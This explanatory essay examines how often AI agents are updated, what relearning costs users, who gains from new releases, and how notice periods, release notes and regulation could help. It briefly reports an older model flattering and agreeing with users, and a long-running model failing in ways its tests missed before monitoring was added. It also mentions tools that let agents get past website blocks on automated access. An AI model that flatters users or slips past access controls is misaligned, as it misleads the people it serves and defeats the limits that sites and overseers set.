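Wage inequality among American men, measured by the standard deviation of log hourly wages, stayed level from 1959 to 1970, then rose by 11 percentage points by 1988. In their paper *1974*, Greenwood and Yorukoglu (1997) linked this rise to faster improvement in machines, which they inferred from a faster fall in the price of new equipment from about 1974. New machines take time to master, and skilled workers master them sooner, so firms want more skilled workers when machines change quickly. Once a machine is familiar, firms can hand it to less skilled workers, who are paid less. They therefore expected the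 pay premium for skill to rise while technology changes fast and to fall when change slows.

People can have a lot to learn about tools they already use. A cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, added no new machinery between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour of work grew by 2.3% a year, or more than 50% over the 20 years.

In Greenwood and Yorukoglu's model, a plant achieves a share μ of its potential. Each period, its skilled workers close part of the remaining gap, 1 − μ, and a plant with more skilled workers closes more of it. A new plant starts with a lower μ when technology is changing faster, because its machines are less familiar.

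A stripped-down version of this can describe people using an agent. Suppose that each week a user closes a share λ of the distance to what the agent could do for them:

μ(next week) = μ + λ(1 − μ).

Let a quick learner close half of the distance each week and a slow learner a tenth, and let every new version put both of them back at 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the gap depends on the time between updates:

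| New version every | Quick learner's average | Slow learner's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 3 weeks | 71% | 55% | 16 points |
| 7 weeks | 86% | 63% | 23 points |
| 26 weeks | 96% | 82% | 14 points |
| 52 weeks | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

The gap between quick and slow learners is widest when a version lasts seven or eight weeks. If versions changed weekly, nobody would have time to learn, and if they changed yearly, even slow learners would mostly catch up. Default models lasted about seven to twelve weeks this autumn, but the overlap is a coincidence, since different learning rates would move the peak. Some intermediate pace will still always favour quick learners most, because they can learn a version before it changes while most others can't.

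The gap also depends on how much each update makes people relearn. If a new version put users back at 90% instead of 50%, every gap in the table would shrink to a fifth, leaving less than five points at seven weeks. The 90% figure is probably more realistic for tasks people know well, because they still know the task after the update. The calculation also leaves out improvements in the agent, which may be worth more to both users than the time they lose.

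### Luck and adaptability

An advantage that moves from person to person concentrates power less than one that stays with the same people. *Technological Acceleration, Skill Transferability and the Rise in Residual Inequality* (Violante, 2002) offers an explanation of wage inequality in which much of it is temporary. When machines improve faster, workers can transfer less of their skill from an old machine to a new one. Their skills and wages then differ more at any given moment, even if they are all equally talented.

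Violante estimates that this accounts for 30% of the rise in American residual inequality, meaning wage differences among workers with similar characteristics such as education. It could also account for most of the transitory part of that rise. In the model, workers get faster raises while they stay in a job and take larger pay cuts when they lose it, and Violante finds support for both in the data.

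Frequent releases could even out users' results if each version of an agent happened to suit a different random group of people. With six versions a year, users' yearly averages would differ only about 41% as much as their results with any single version (one divided by the square root of six). But if the same people learn every version first, their gains add up, and their temporary advantage becomes effectively permanent because it returns with each release.

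*General Purpose Technology and Wage Inequality* (Aghion, Howitt and Violante, 2002) models an advantage of this more persistent kind. All young workers in the model can use the newest technology, but only some older workers are adaptable enough to move to it. Experience makes an older worker 1 + η times as productive as a beginner on a technology they already know, and 1 + τη times as productive on the next one, where τ is the share of experience that carries over.

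Suppose experience adds 50% to a worker's output on the old technology. An adaptable worker who carries over a fifth of that gain is 10% more productive than a beginner on the new technology, while one who carries over four fifths is 40% more productive. So when more skill carries over, adaptable workers gain more from switching, and inequality rises.

The two models explain different gaps, so this result doesn't contradict Violante's own, where inequality rises because *less* skill carries over. Violante's model compares similar workers who happen to be at different points in learning a machine, while this one compares workers who can move to the newest technology with workers who can't.

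For agents, the model of adaptability probably fits better, because much of what people know seems to survive an update. An experienced user gets ahead mainly by applying old knowledge to a stronger AI model, rather than because others have lost theirs. The model of adaptability also fits the fact that, after the early 1970s, the pay of American workers with 25 years of experience rose by 20% relative to that of workers with five. Faster technological change alone should have made old experience less valuable.

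Education can reduce the adaptable workers' advantage by making more workers adaptable. In Aghion and colleagues' model, people study more when adaptability pays better, but with numbers chosen to match the American economy, the extra study offset only part of the rise in inequality.

In this model, a worker who can't adapt keeps the old machine and the full value of their experience with it. People who use hosted agents are worse off in one respect, because the provider can withdraw the old version.

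Wage history provides only suggestive evidence about AI. Aghion and colleagues note that other economists attribute part of the rise in inequality to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and foreign trade. All three models also concern how much technology improves over years, not how many releases a company splits that improvement into.

### Heavy users and heavy-using firms

Direct evidence on AI comes mostly from OpenAI's usage data. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) compared how much reasoning subscribers to the $20 Plus plan used, measured in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model generates as it works. A power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. Each of the power users' messages led to almost three times as much reasoning, which implies that they also sent more than twice as many messages.

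These people pay for the same plan, so the gap isn't due to price. It may be due to skill, but it may also reflect what people want. A subscriber who mainly asks for recipes is not losing power to one who spends the day on engineering problems. Because this is a single comparison, it can't show whether new releases widened the gap.

OpenAI's business data do show a widening gap between firms. Every month the company ranks its enterprise customers by how many tokens its models generate per active user. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the top 10%, which it calls frontier firms, with typical firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June.

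Their workers did not necessarily get 8.3 times as much done, because tokens measure the volume of output and not its value. OpenAI acknowledges that a short answer can be very useful and a long one can add little. An agent that works on a program for an hour generates far more text than a chatbot that answers a question, even if the program is bad or the agent keeps repeating failed steps. Codex accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT tokens in June.

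The figures also don't show that the same firms stayed ahead. OpenAI redoes the ranking each month, so the frontier firms of June may not be those of January. The gap could triple even if different firms were in the top 10% each month. OpenAI would have to publish how many of January's frontier firms were still in the top 10% in June for readers to tell whether an advantage is becoming entrenched.

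The typical firms' token use also grew over the year, by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 depending on the industry, so they fell behind only in relative terms.

OpenAI offers both groups the same models, so access to better ones doesn't explain the gap. Frontier firms set up their agents differently. In a typical week, 21% of their active users use plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. For skills, which are reusable instructions, the figures are 19% and 3%. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals*, put the gap in tokens at 3.5 times. It attributed 36% of that gap to the number of messages and the rest to how much work each message set off.

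OpenAI earns more when companies use more AI, so it has an interest in telling them that they are falling behind. But in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, Forlini (2026) notes that a longer report OpenAI published in August found no meaningful association between firms' revenue per employee and how many tokens or messages their staff used, after controlling for other factors.

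Among OpenAI's customers, firms that already earned more per employee were not using AI more intensively, other things being equal, so heavy use doesn't simply follow existing wealth. That result can't show whether heavy use raises revenue, because the revenue figures come from before the firms adopted ChatGPT.

Within firms, early-career employees use AI the most and executives the least. Heavier use doesn't give junior employees more power than executives, because an executive who never opens ChatGPT can still decide what those employees do with it and who gets the profits.

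It is also hard to tell how much the pace of releases contributed to the widening gap. Providers released many new models in the first half of 2026, but agents were also spreading to new kinds of work. Between February and the summer, the number of people using Codex each week grew 108-fold in legal jobs and fivefold in engineering. Some firms would probably have moved faster than others even if the model had stayed the same. Daily figures would allow a more informative test. If quick learning explains the gap, the gap should widen in the weeks after a release and narrow as other firms catch up, as it does in the calculation above.

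### What good instructions are worth

Bargaining is easier to study than firms' success because researchers can fix what is at stake. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated over a used Toyota Camry. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get a Camry from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 for the two sides to divide.

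Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for buying and another for selling. They could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them. The researchers paid a bonus that rose with the share of the $4,000 that a participant's agents won, so everyone had the same goal. A separate group of people negotiated directly over the same car.

eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated customers, gives further figures. The agents of 299 people, all running on the same model, met each other in a round-robin tournament, and 304 people took part in the direct negotiations. About 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the money came from who had written their instructions. eLLMo sells carefully written instructions, so it has a reason to stress this result, but the experiment's design does make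 it hard to blame the model.

According to Imas's slides, personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation, while a numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%. *Agentic Interactions* calls the underlying ability "machine fluency", meaning how well people can get an agent to pursue their objectives.

Differences in this ability evidently cost people money, but the experiment offers little evidence that agents make bargaining much more unequal overall. eLLMo reports that the variance of results was 16.5% higher between agents than between people. The standard deviation, which is easier to picture because it is in dollars, was only about 8% higher.

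The larger change was in who did well. Women who sold the car in person got worse results than men, but women's selling agents did better than men's. Equal splits of the money also fell from about 35% of deals to 14%. Someone who relied on the other side's sense of fairness would have lost by delegating, while a poor haggler who wrote clearly could have gained.

The 73% also may not reflect lasting skill, because a person may have hit on a good playbook by luck and all the negotiations were about one car. To find out whether fluent people stay ahead as models change, researchers would have to bring the same participants back for a different negotiation with a newer model. Imas and colleagues report in their slides that better models made "not much of a difference", but they give no figures. If that holds up, it suggests that new releases neither remove the gap between people nor widen it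 much.

### Better instructions or a better model?

Anthropic reached a different conclusion about what matters when agents trade. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Anthropic then gave each of them a $100 budget and an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents traded real belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, without consulting anyone.

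Anthropic ran the market four times, although people exchanged goods only on the basis of one run. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Some participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, so Anthropic could compare the effect of a better model with the effect of tougher instructions:

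| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 points (could be chance) | +5.2 points (could be chance) |
| Price received for an item | +$2.68 | About +$1 (could be chance) |
| Price paid for an item | −$2.45 | +$0.56 (could be chance) |

The average price was $20.05, so the better model was worth 12% to 13% of that to either a buyer or a seller. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, a seller's agent sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

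Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its results and those of Imas and colleagues, but both could be right. All the agents in the car negotiation ran on one model, so nobody could gain from having a better one. In Anthropic's market, Claude had interviewed everyone, which probably removed much of the difference between people who write good instructions and people who don't. Asking sellers for a minimum price, for example, protects those who would have forgotten to state one.

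Aggression is also a poor substitute for skill. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which agents prompted by people held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Agents with both warm and dominant styles tended to do better, so a person who only tells an agent to be tough may be leaving out the warmth that also helps.

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of 28 people who ranked their results from a run with each model, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. But a sample this small could easily miss a real preference. Even if 70% of people would prefer their Opus results, it would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time.

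Other work finds that the choice of model matters. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which AI agents had "wildly different negotiation skills". *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that different providers' models divided the gains differently, and that these differences persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate skill from access. They distinguish whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. These are mostly matters of access, although the researchers include digital literacy under the first. They add that people with equal access can still get very different results, depending on what they know about the task and how well they use and supervise agents.

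Frequent releases could affect access by letting some people use each new model earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, reached OpenAI's Work and Codex products six days before it reached ordinary chat. Suppose models improve by an amount *g* each day, a new one comes out every *T* days, and some users get it *d* days late. Each release is then an improvement of *gT*, and the late users are behind for a fraction *d*/*T* of the time. Their average disadvantage is

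(*d*/*T*) × *gT* = *dg*.

Early users' advantage depends on how fast the models improve and how long others wait for them, not on the time between releases. If a company releases half as often and the delay stays the same, late users wait half as often, but for jumps that are twice as large.

In Anthropic's results, having Opus instead of Haiku was worth about $2.50 a deal. If a year of progress were worth the same, someone who always got new models 20 days late would lose an average of about 14 cents a deal, while someone whose plan never offered the better model would lose the full $2.50. On these assumptions, ordinary users would lose much more from companies reserving their best models for expensive plans than from power users switching to new models on the first day.

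### When AI helps the least skilled most

There is good evidence that AI can also narrow gaps between workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that among customer-support staff given an AI assistant, the least experienced gained the most. Good suggestions can help a novice handle a complaint much as an experienced colleague would, but they help the colleague less because the colleague already knows what to say. Sharp and colleagues list three other studies with similar results, including experiments on writing and programming.

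They doubt that the same will be true of agents that carry out whole jobs. Suppose, for example, that an expert completes ten jobs a day and a novice six. An assistant that halves the difference brings the novice up to eight. If each of them instead directs five agents, and each agent gets as much done as its user could alone, the expert completes 50 jobs and the novice 30. The ratio between them is the same as it was without AI, but the difference has grown from four jobs a day to 20.

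If experts can also supervise more agents at once, the ratio will grow too. But agents may supply some of the missing expertise, as the assistant did, and then the novice's agents would do more than six jobs each. The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is stronger. In Claude Code, programmers' lead over other occupations held steady. Sharp and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which generative AI had uneven effects on entrepreneurs in Kenya.

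Skill may matter less as agents become easier to use. Sharp and colleagues expect that setting goals for agents will require a lot of digital literacy at first, but that technical skill will become less important as people can explain more of what they want in ordinary language. They point to ChatGPT's rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries, which far exceeded that of earlier, more technical AI tools. OpenAI likewise found that Vietnam and Pakistan are among the countries whose subscribers use agent tools the most. However, a $20 monthly subscription is expensive in those countries, so subscribers there are probably unusually keen.

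Such improvements reach users through updates. If, to keep experienced users' knowledge from going out of date, a company stopped changing its agent, beginners would be left with the version that is harder to use.

### From better deals to political power

Researchers have measured advantages in dollars per trade or tokens per user, but the arguments about political power are still mostly predictions. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-funded groups could use large numbers of agents to run influence campaigns or flood public consultations. Agents could also help small campaigns draft policy proposals and help poorer people claim benefits they are entitled to. Nobody has yet measured which of these effects is larger.

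The pace of releases seems unlikely to determine whether power concentrates among skilled users. A group that wants to flood a consultation with 10,000 AI-written comments needs money to run the agents and people willing to do it. It gains little from learning the newest version a few weeks before everyone else.

Agents could also give ordinary users more power over companies. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that an agent acting for a user could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and make it easier to leave a service. Wealthy people already have lawyers and assistants to do this. A household that disputes two bills a year could gain a lot from a competent agent, even if a power user's agent is better.

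Pattison and colleagues think the main obstacle is that websites can shut agents out. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times all restrict automated access in their terms of service. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, a court's preliminary ruling suggests that agents need permission from both the user and the website.

These restrictions may favour skilled users more than updates do. Pattison and colleagues describe tools that get around the blocks, for instance by letting an agent control a browser where the user is already logged in. People who can set up such a tool may keep their agents working after ordinary users' agents have stopped.

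Companies that provide agents also gain power from deciding when to change them. Sharp and colleagues note that users of a hosted model may have little control over updates and can come to depend on the provider. Those with the fewest alternatives are likely to depend on it most. A skilled user may adapt to a new version within days, but usually has no more say than anyone else in whether the old one stays available.

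## Would fewer, smaller or better-announced releases help?

To make updates easier on users, a provider could release less often, change less each time, or give more warning. OpenAI has long argued that frequent releases are a safety measure, because people cope better with many small changes than with a few large ones.

### The case for many small steps

The argument for gradual release was first about society as a whole. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to AGI, meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work, is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, try it themselves and write rules for it while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this policy *iterative deployment* and adds that the company learns from each release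 how to make the next one safer.

Some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group inside the company access to a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The company counts this as evidence for iterative deployment. It is good evidence for trying a model on a small group first, but not for changing the default for everyone every seven weeks.

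A better example of a small public step comes from June 2025. OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automatic monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The update was only meant to adjust the length of answers, so OpenAI could undo it without taking much else away. If the same fault had been part of a yearly overhaul, OpenAI would have had to withdraw all of it or leave the fault in place while looking for the cause.

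Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the way the company makes this case biases it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such evidence would be especially hard to produce for the errors that matter to someone with an email agent, since nobody can show before a release that the agent will, for example, agree to the wrong rent.

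### How many steps?

A simple formula shows what the argument needs to assume. Suppose an agent changes by a total amount *D* over a year, and the provider splits the change into *n* equal releases. Each release costs the user a fixed amount *f*, for noticing it, looking through the settings and being careful for a few days. It also costs some relearning. If the cost of relearning grows with the square of the size of the step, each release costs *f* + *c*(*D*/*n*)², and the year costs

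*nf* + *cD*²/*n*.

With *D* = 10, *c* = 1 and *f* = 4, five releases are much better than one or twenty. But if relearning simply grows in proportion to the step, its total for the year is *cD* however the provider divides it, and every extra release only adds another *f*:

| Releases a year | Total cost if relearning grows with the square of the step | Total cost if it grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
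| 1 | 104 | 14 |
| 2 | 58 | 18 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 85 | 90 |

In the squared case, the best step size is √(*f*/*c*), or 2 units here, and it does not depend on *D*. If models improved twice as fast, the provider should therefore release twice as often, and the user's yearly burden would double from 40 to 80. Being a few releases away from the best number adds little to the burden. At the original rate of improvement, either three or eight releases a year would keep it below 46.

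There seem to be no published measurements of *f* or *c* for agents, or of how relearning grows with the size of a change. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Smaller releases could help because a small enough change may require no relearning. The email user from earlier could safely skip checking as long as fewer than about one reply in sixty was wrong. If the agent had been making no mistakes in those replies, the user could ignore an update that spoiled 1% of them, but would have to check every reply again after one that spoiled 5%. However, ten updates that each spoiled 1% of the replies could together leave nearly 10% of them wrong, without any single change being big enough for the user to notice.

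There is some support for fewer, larger releases. In Xu and Wu's comparison, a user who skipped GPT-5.5 would have met fewer new errors in mathematics than in either of the two smaller upgrades. Jovanovic and Nyarko's model gives a similar result. With the numbers used earlier, someone who knows a technology perfectly has an uncertainty of 0.25 after moving up one grade and 0.375 after moving up two at once, which is only 50% more for a jump twice as large.

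The formula also leaves out what people lose by waiting. If the provider saves up improvements and releases them at the end of each interval, users are on average *D*/2*n* behind what they could have had. Suppose each unit of improvement is worth 4 a year. With proportional relearning, the total loss, including waiting, is 34 for one release a year, 28 for two and 34 for five, so a single yearly release no longer has the lowest total.

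The best argument for frequent releases is probably that users get improvements and fixes sooner. The argument that small changes are easier to learn is weaker, at least for someone trying to remember where an agent makes mistakes.

### The week GPT-4o disappeared

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Existing conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted that consumers had no transition period, because the old models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5.

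Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who had lost a working routine and others who had lost something closer to a companion. One post calling the launch a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes. Its writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

OpenAI quickly reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o. In a post on 8 August that Willison reproduced, Sam Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep using the model and that ChatGPT would make it clearer which model was answering. He later said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake. By the Tuesday after his post, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, and OpenAI had promised "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model again, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More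 Legacy Models*.

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure makes the loss sound smaller than it was. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users, so the share among people who could choose it must have been higher. And 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users that Platformer reported in August 2025 would be 700,000 people, although OpenAI may have been counting from a smaller daily total. Business customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

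OpenAI brought the model back within days, so it evidently had no pressing technical reason to withdraw it overnight. A few months of overlap also seems to have been enough for most people, if the 0.1% figure is roughly right. But OpenAI restored the model only for paying users, although it had moved free users to GPT-5 just as abruptly.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety. People were mainly upset about tone and broken routines in a chatbot, and part of the first day's anger came from a fault in the software that chose between models, which Altman admitted had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Users protest when they notice a change. Someone whose agent has become worse at handling dates won't know to complain until it causes a visible mistake, such as a friend arriving on the wrong day, so a provider can't rely on protests to find out which updates are dangerous.

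### Notice, and versions people can keep

Companies already promise to notify software developers before retiring a model, since products built on it could otherwise break without warning. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*, though an undated version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, promises six months' notice and guarantees availability for at least a year from launch. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after launch for the models it hosts and closes them to new customers after 12 months.

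ChatGPT's users have had less:

| Who is affected | Notice before the model goes |
|---|---|
| Developers using OpenAI's models | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants |
| Developers using Anthropic's models | At least 60 days |
| ChatGPT users, GPT-4o, August 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT users, GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days |
| ChatGPT users, GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days |
| ChatGPT users, o3, August 2026 | 90 days |

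Developers get the longest warning, even though they could learn a new version fastest because they can run a thousand test cases in an afternoon. On the earlier estimate, learning when to trust a version takes about 18 days at ten emails a day and six months at one a day, so 15 days' notice is too short for either user. The six months that OpenAI gives developers would be about right for the user with one email a day, if both versions were available throughout and the user tried the new one.

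Longer notice costs money because the provider has to keep more models available, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity of doing that rise roughly in line with the number of models. The number running at once is about the number of releases a year multiplied by the years each one is supported. If a company releases a new version of a product every ten weeks and supports each for 18 months, it has to run about eight versions at once, compared with one or two if it released once a year. A company that released less often could therefore afford to support each version for much longer, and ordinary users might gain more from the longer support than from the slower pace.

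Retirement notices also don't cover the most common kind of change, which is when the app moves users to a new model while the old one is still available. When OpenAI moved people whose menu read "Latest" to GPT-6, many could have gone back to the old model, but only if they had noticed the switch and knew what to look for in the menu. It would help more if the app asked users, when it switched models, whether they wanted to keep the old one for a few weeks. Administrators of business and university accounts already have a similar option, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains how they can turn on older models for a limited transition period.

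An old version may lack safety improvements, though. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less inclined than its predecessors to flatter and agree with users, so people who went back to GPT-4o were returning to a model that did this more. For the same reason, OpenAI reserves the right to give shorter notice when safety requires it, and Microsoft to retire a model early over a security problem.

OpenAI partly solved this problem in October 2025. It had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress better, and it began sending sensitive parts of conversations to that model even when the user had selected another non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o. Users kept their familiar version for most purposes and got the newer one where the older one was riskiest. Agents could work similarly, with an old model doing the work and an up-to-date automatic check reviewing its actions. But the system would then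 behave in two different ways, and the user would have to know or guess which part was acting.

### Release notes people could act on

In its note for the May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI promised answers that were easier to read and more natural, with fewer bullet points. It also announced that canvas, a separate window for writing and code, would no longer work with the model. Users could prepare for losing canvas, but they could not learn from the note which of their usual requests the new version handled worse and they should therefore check again.

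A note from February 2026 explains that on 10 January OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at its Standard and Light settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It accidentally shortened the Extended setting too, and restored it on 4 February. For those 25 days, people who had asked for more careful thought on hard questions got less of it than before. If OpenAI took that long to correct its own change, an ordinary user had little hope of working out from the answers what had happened.

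A good release note for an agent would list the tasks it now does less reliably, any changed defaults, and what users should check for the next week or two. Providers could learn most of this by running the old and new versions on the same tasks, as researchers already do. But providers have a commercial reason not to advertise the losses, and few people would read the notes.

Showing people a difference might work better than describing it. In the experiment with the coloured balls and lava, people were much better at judging an update when they saw the case where the two versions differed most. An email agent could do the same by drafting answers to last month's messages with the new model and showing its user the three that had changed most. That would take extra computing and require the provider to process old mail again. It would suit drafts better than actions, because rerunning an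 action could repeat it, such as booking the same flight twice.

Some of an agent's behaviour could also stay fixed while the model changes. Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has included rules that agents should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, prefer reversible steps and disclose side effects. Users would have less to relearn if every version followed these rules equally well, but they can't tell from the rules how well a new version follows them.

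### Training a new version to keep old answers

Developers can also try to prevent new errors in the first place. To the ordinary training penalty, Bansal and colleagues add a term they call *dissonance*:

*L*_c = *L* + *λ*_c × *D*.

Here *L* is the ordinary penalty on a training example, and *D* is dissonance, not the total change as in the formula above. *D* equals *L* if the old version got the example right and zero if it didn't. The developer chooses *λ*_c, which sets how much new errors matter.

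Suppose the new version gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. The ordinary penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. With *λ*_c = 2, the penalty stays at 0.51 if the old version was wrong on that example, but rises to 1.53 if the old version was right. Training therefore gives three times as much weight to keeping the old version's right answers as to correcting its wrong ones.

Bansal and colleagues also tried making the new version imitate the old one's probabilities. This teaches the new version the old one's mistakes too, so a stricter variant imitates the old version only where it was right. When they plotted accuracy against compatibility, they found that a developer could make an update noticeably more compatible while losing little accuracy, but had to give up a good deal of accuracy to avoid new errors almost completely.

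They tested this on small systems that choose between two answers. An agent is harder to train this way, because an email to a landlord has no single right answer and the provider may not know which of the old agent's emails were good. The provider would have to build a large set of tasks with outcomes it could check. It could then give the most weight to serious mistakes and to the kinds of work that people have stopped checking.

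In the earlier formula, better notice lowers the fixed cost *f*, and more compatible updates lower the relearning cost *c*. With five releases a year and squared relearning costs, reducing *f* from 4 to 1 would lower the yearly total from 40 to 25. Reducing *c* from 1 to 0.25 would have the same effect, and doing both would lower the total to 10. Changing only the number of releases could not bring it below 40. These numbers are invented, but a provider that wants to help its users probably has more to gain from making each update easier to adapt to than from finding the ideal pace.

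### Would a slowdown reach users?

Some of the most prominent calls to slow AI down this autumn came from Anthropic, which releases a new top model every ten weeks or so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he expected that "progress will still seem fast". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements, including outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

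The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that companies would have to wait before using the model for their own AI research. This wait would not by itself stop a company from selling the model to the public in the meantime, so it would not necessarily give users a rest from new releases.

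Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this so short that it is nearly useless against the danger of runaway AI progress. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They expect such short delays because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

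Even a compulsory wait before public release would do little to help users keep up, because it would delay every release equally and leave the gaps between them unchanged. According to endoflife.date, OpenAI released seven models to developers between 26 October and 19 November. If each had waited 60 days, they would have arrived between 25 December and 18 January. To give users more time with each version, a rule would have to set a minimum interval between changes to a default.

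Users are more likely to notice Anthropic's other step. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported the delay. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. If the release is delayed by the same amount, Claude's users will have about six more weeks before that model arrives. But Anthropic could still release new versions of its current models in the meantime, and users would then get as many updates as before, only smaller ones.

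### What European law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally required AI providers, and organisations that use AI, to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened this requirement in July. Providers and organisations must now take measures to *support* the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty still covers only staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, so it doesn't cover a customer who pays $20 a month for an agent at home.

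The same regulation postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include duties on human oversight. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that these duties are unchanged for the Act's eight listed categories of use. They will apply to those categories from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. At this autumn's pace, a provider will have replaced its default model another four to seven times before the earlier date. An agent that sorts household email is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway. Since August, the Act has also required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, but this does not help them tell one version of it from the next.

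One clause is relevant to the pace of updates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply will come under them only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies will therefore have a reason to leave older systems unchanged, which would suit people who have learned to use them, or to change them in steps that are each too small to count as significant.
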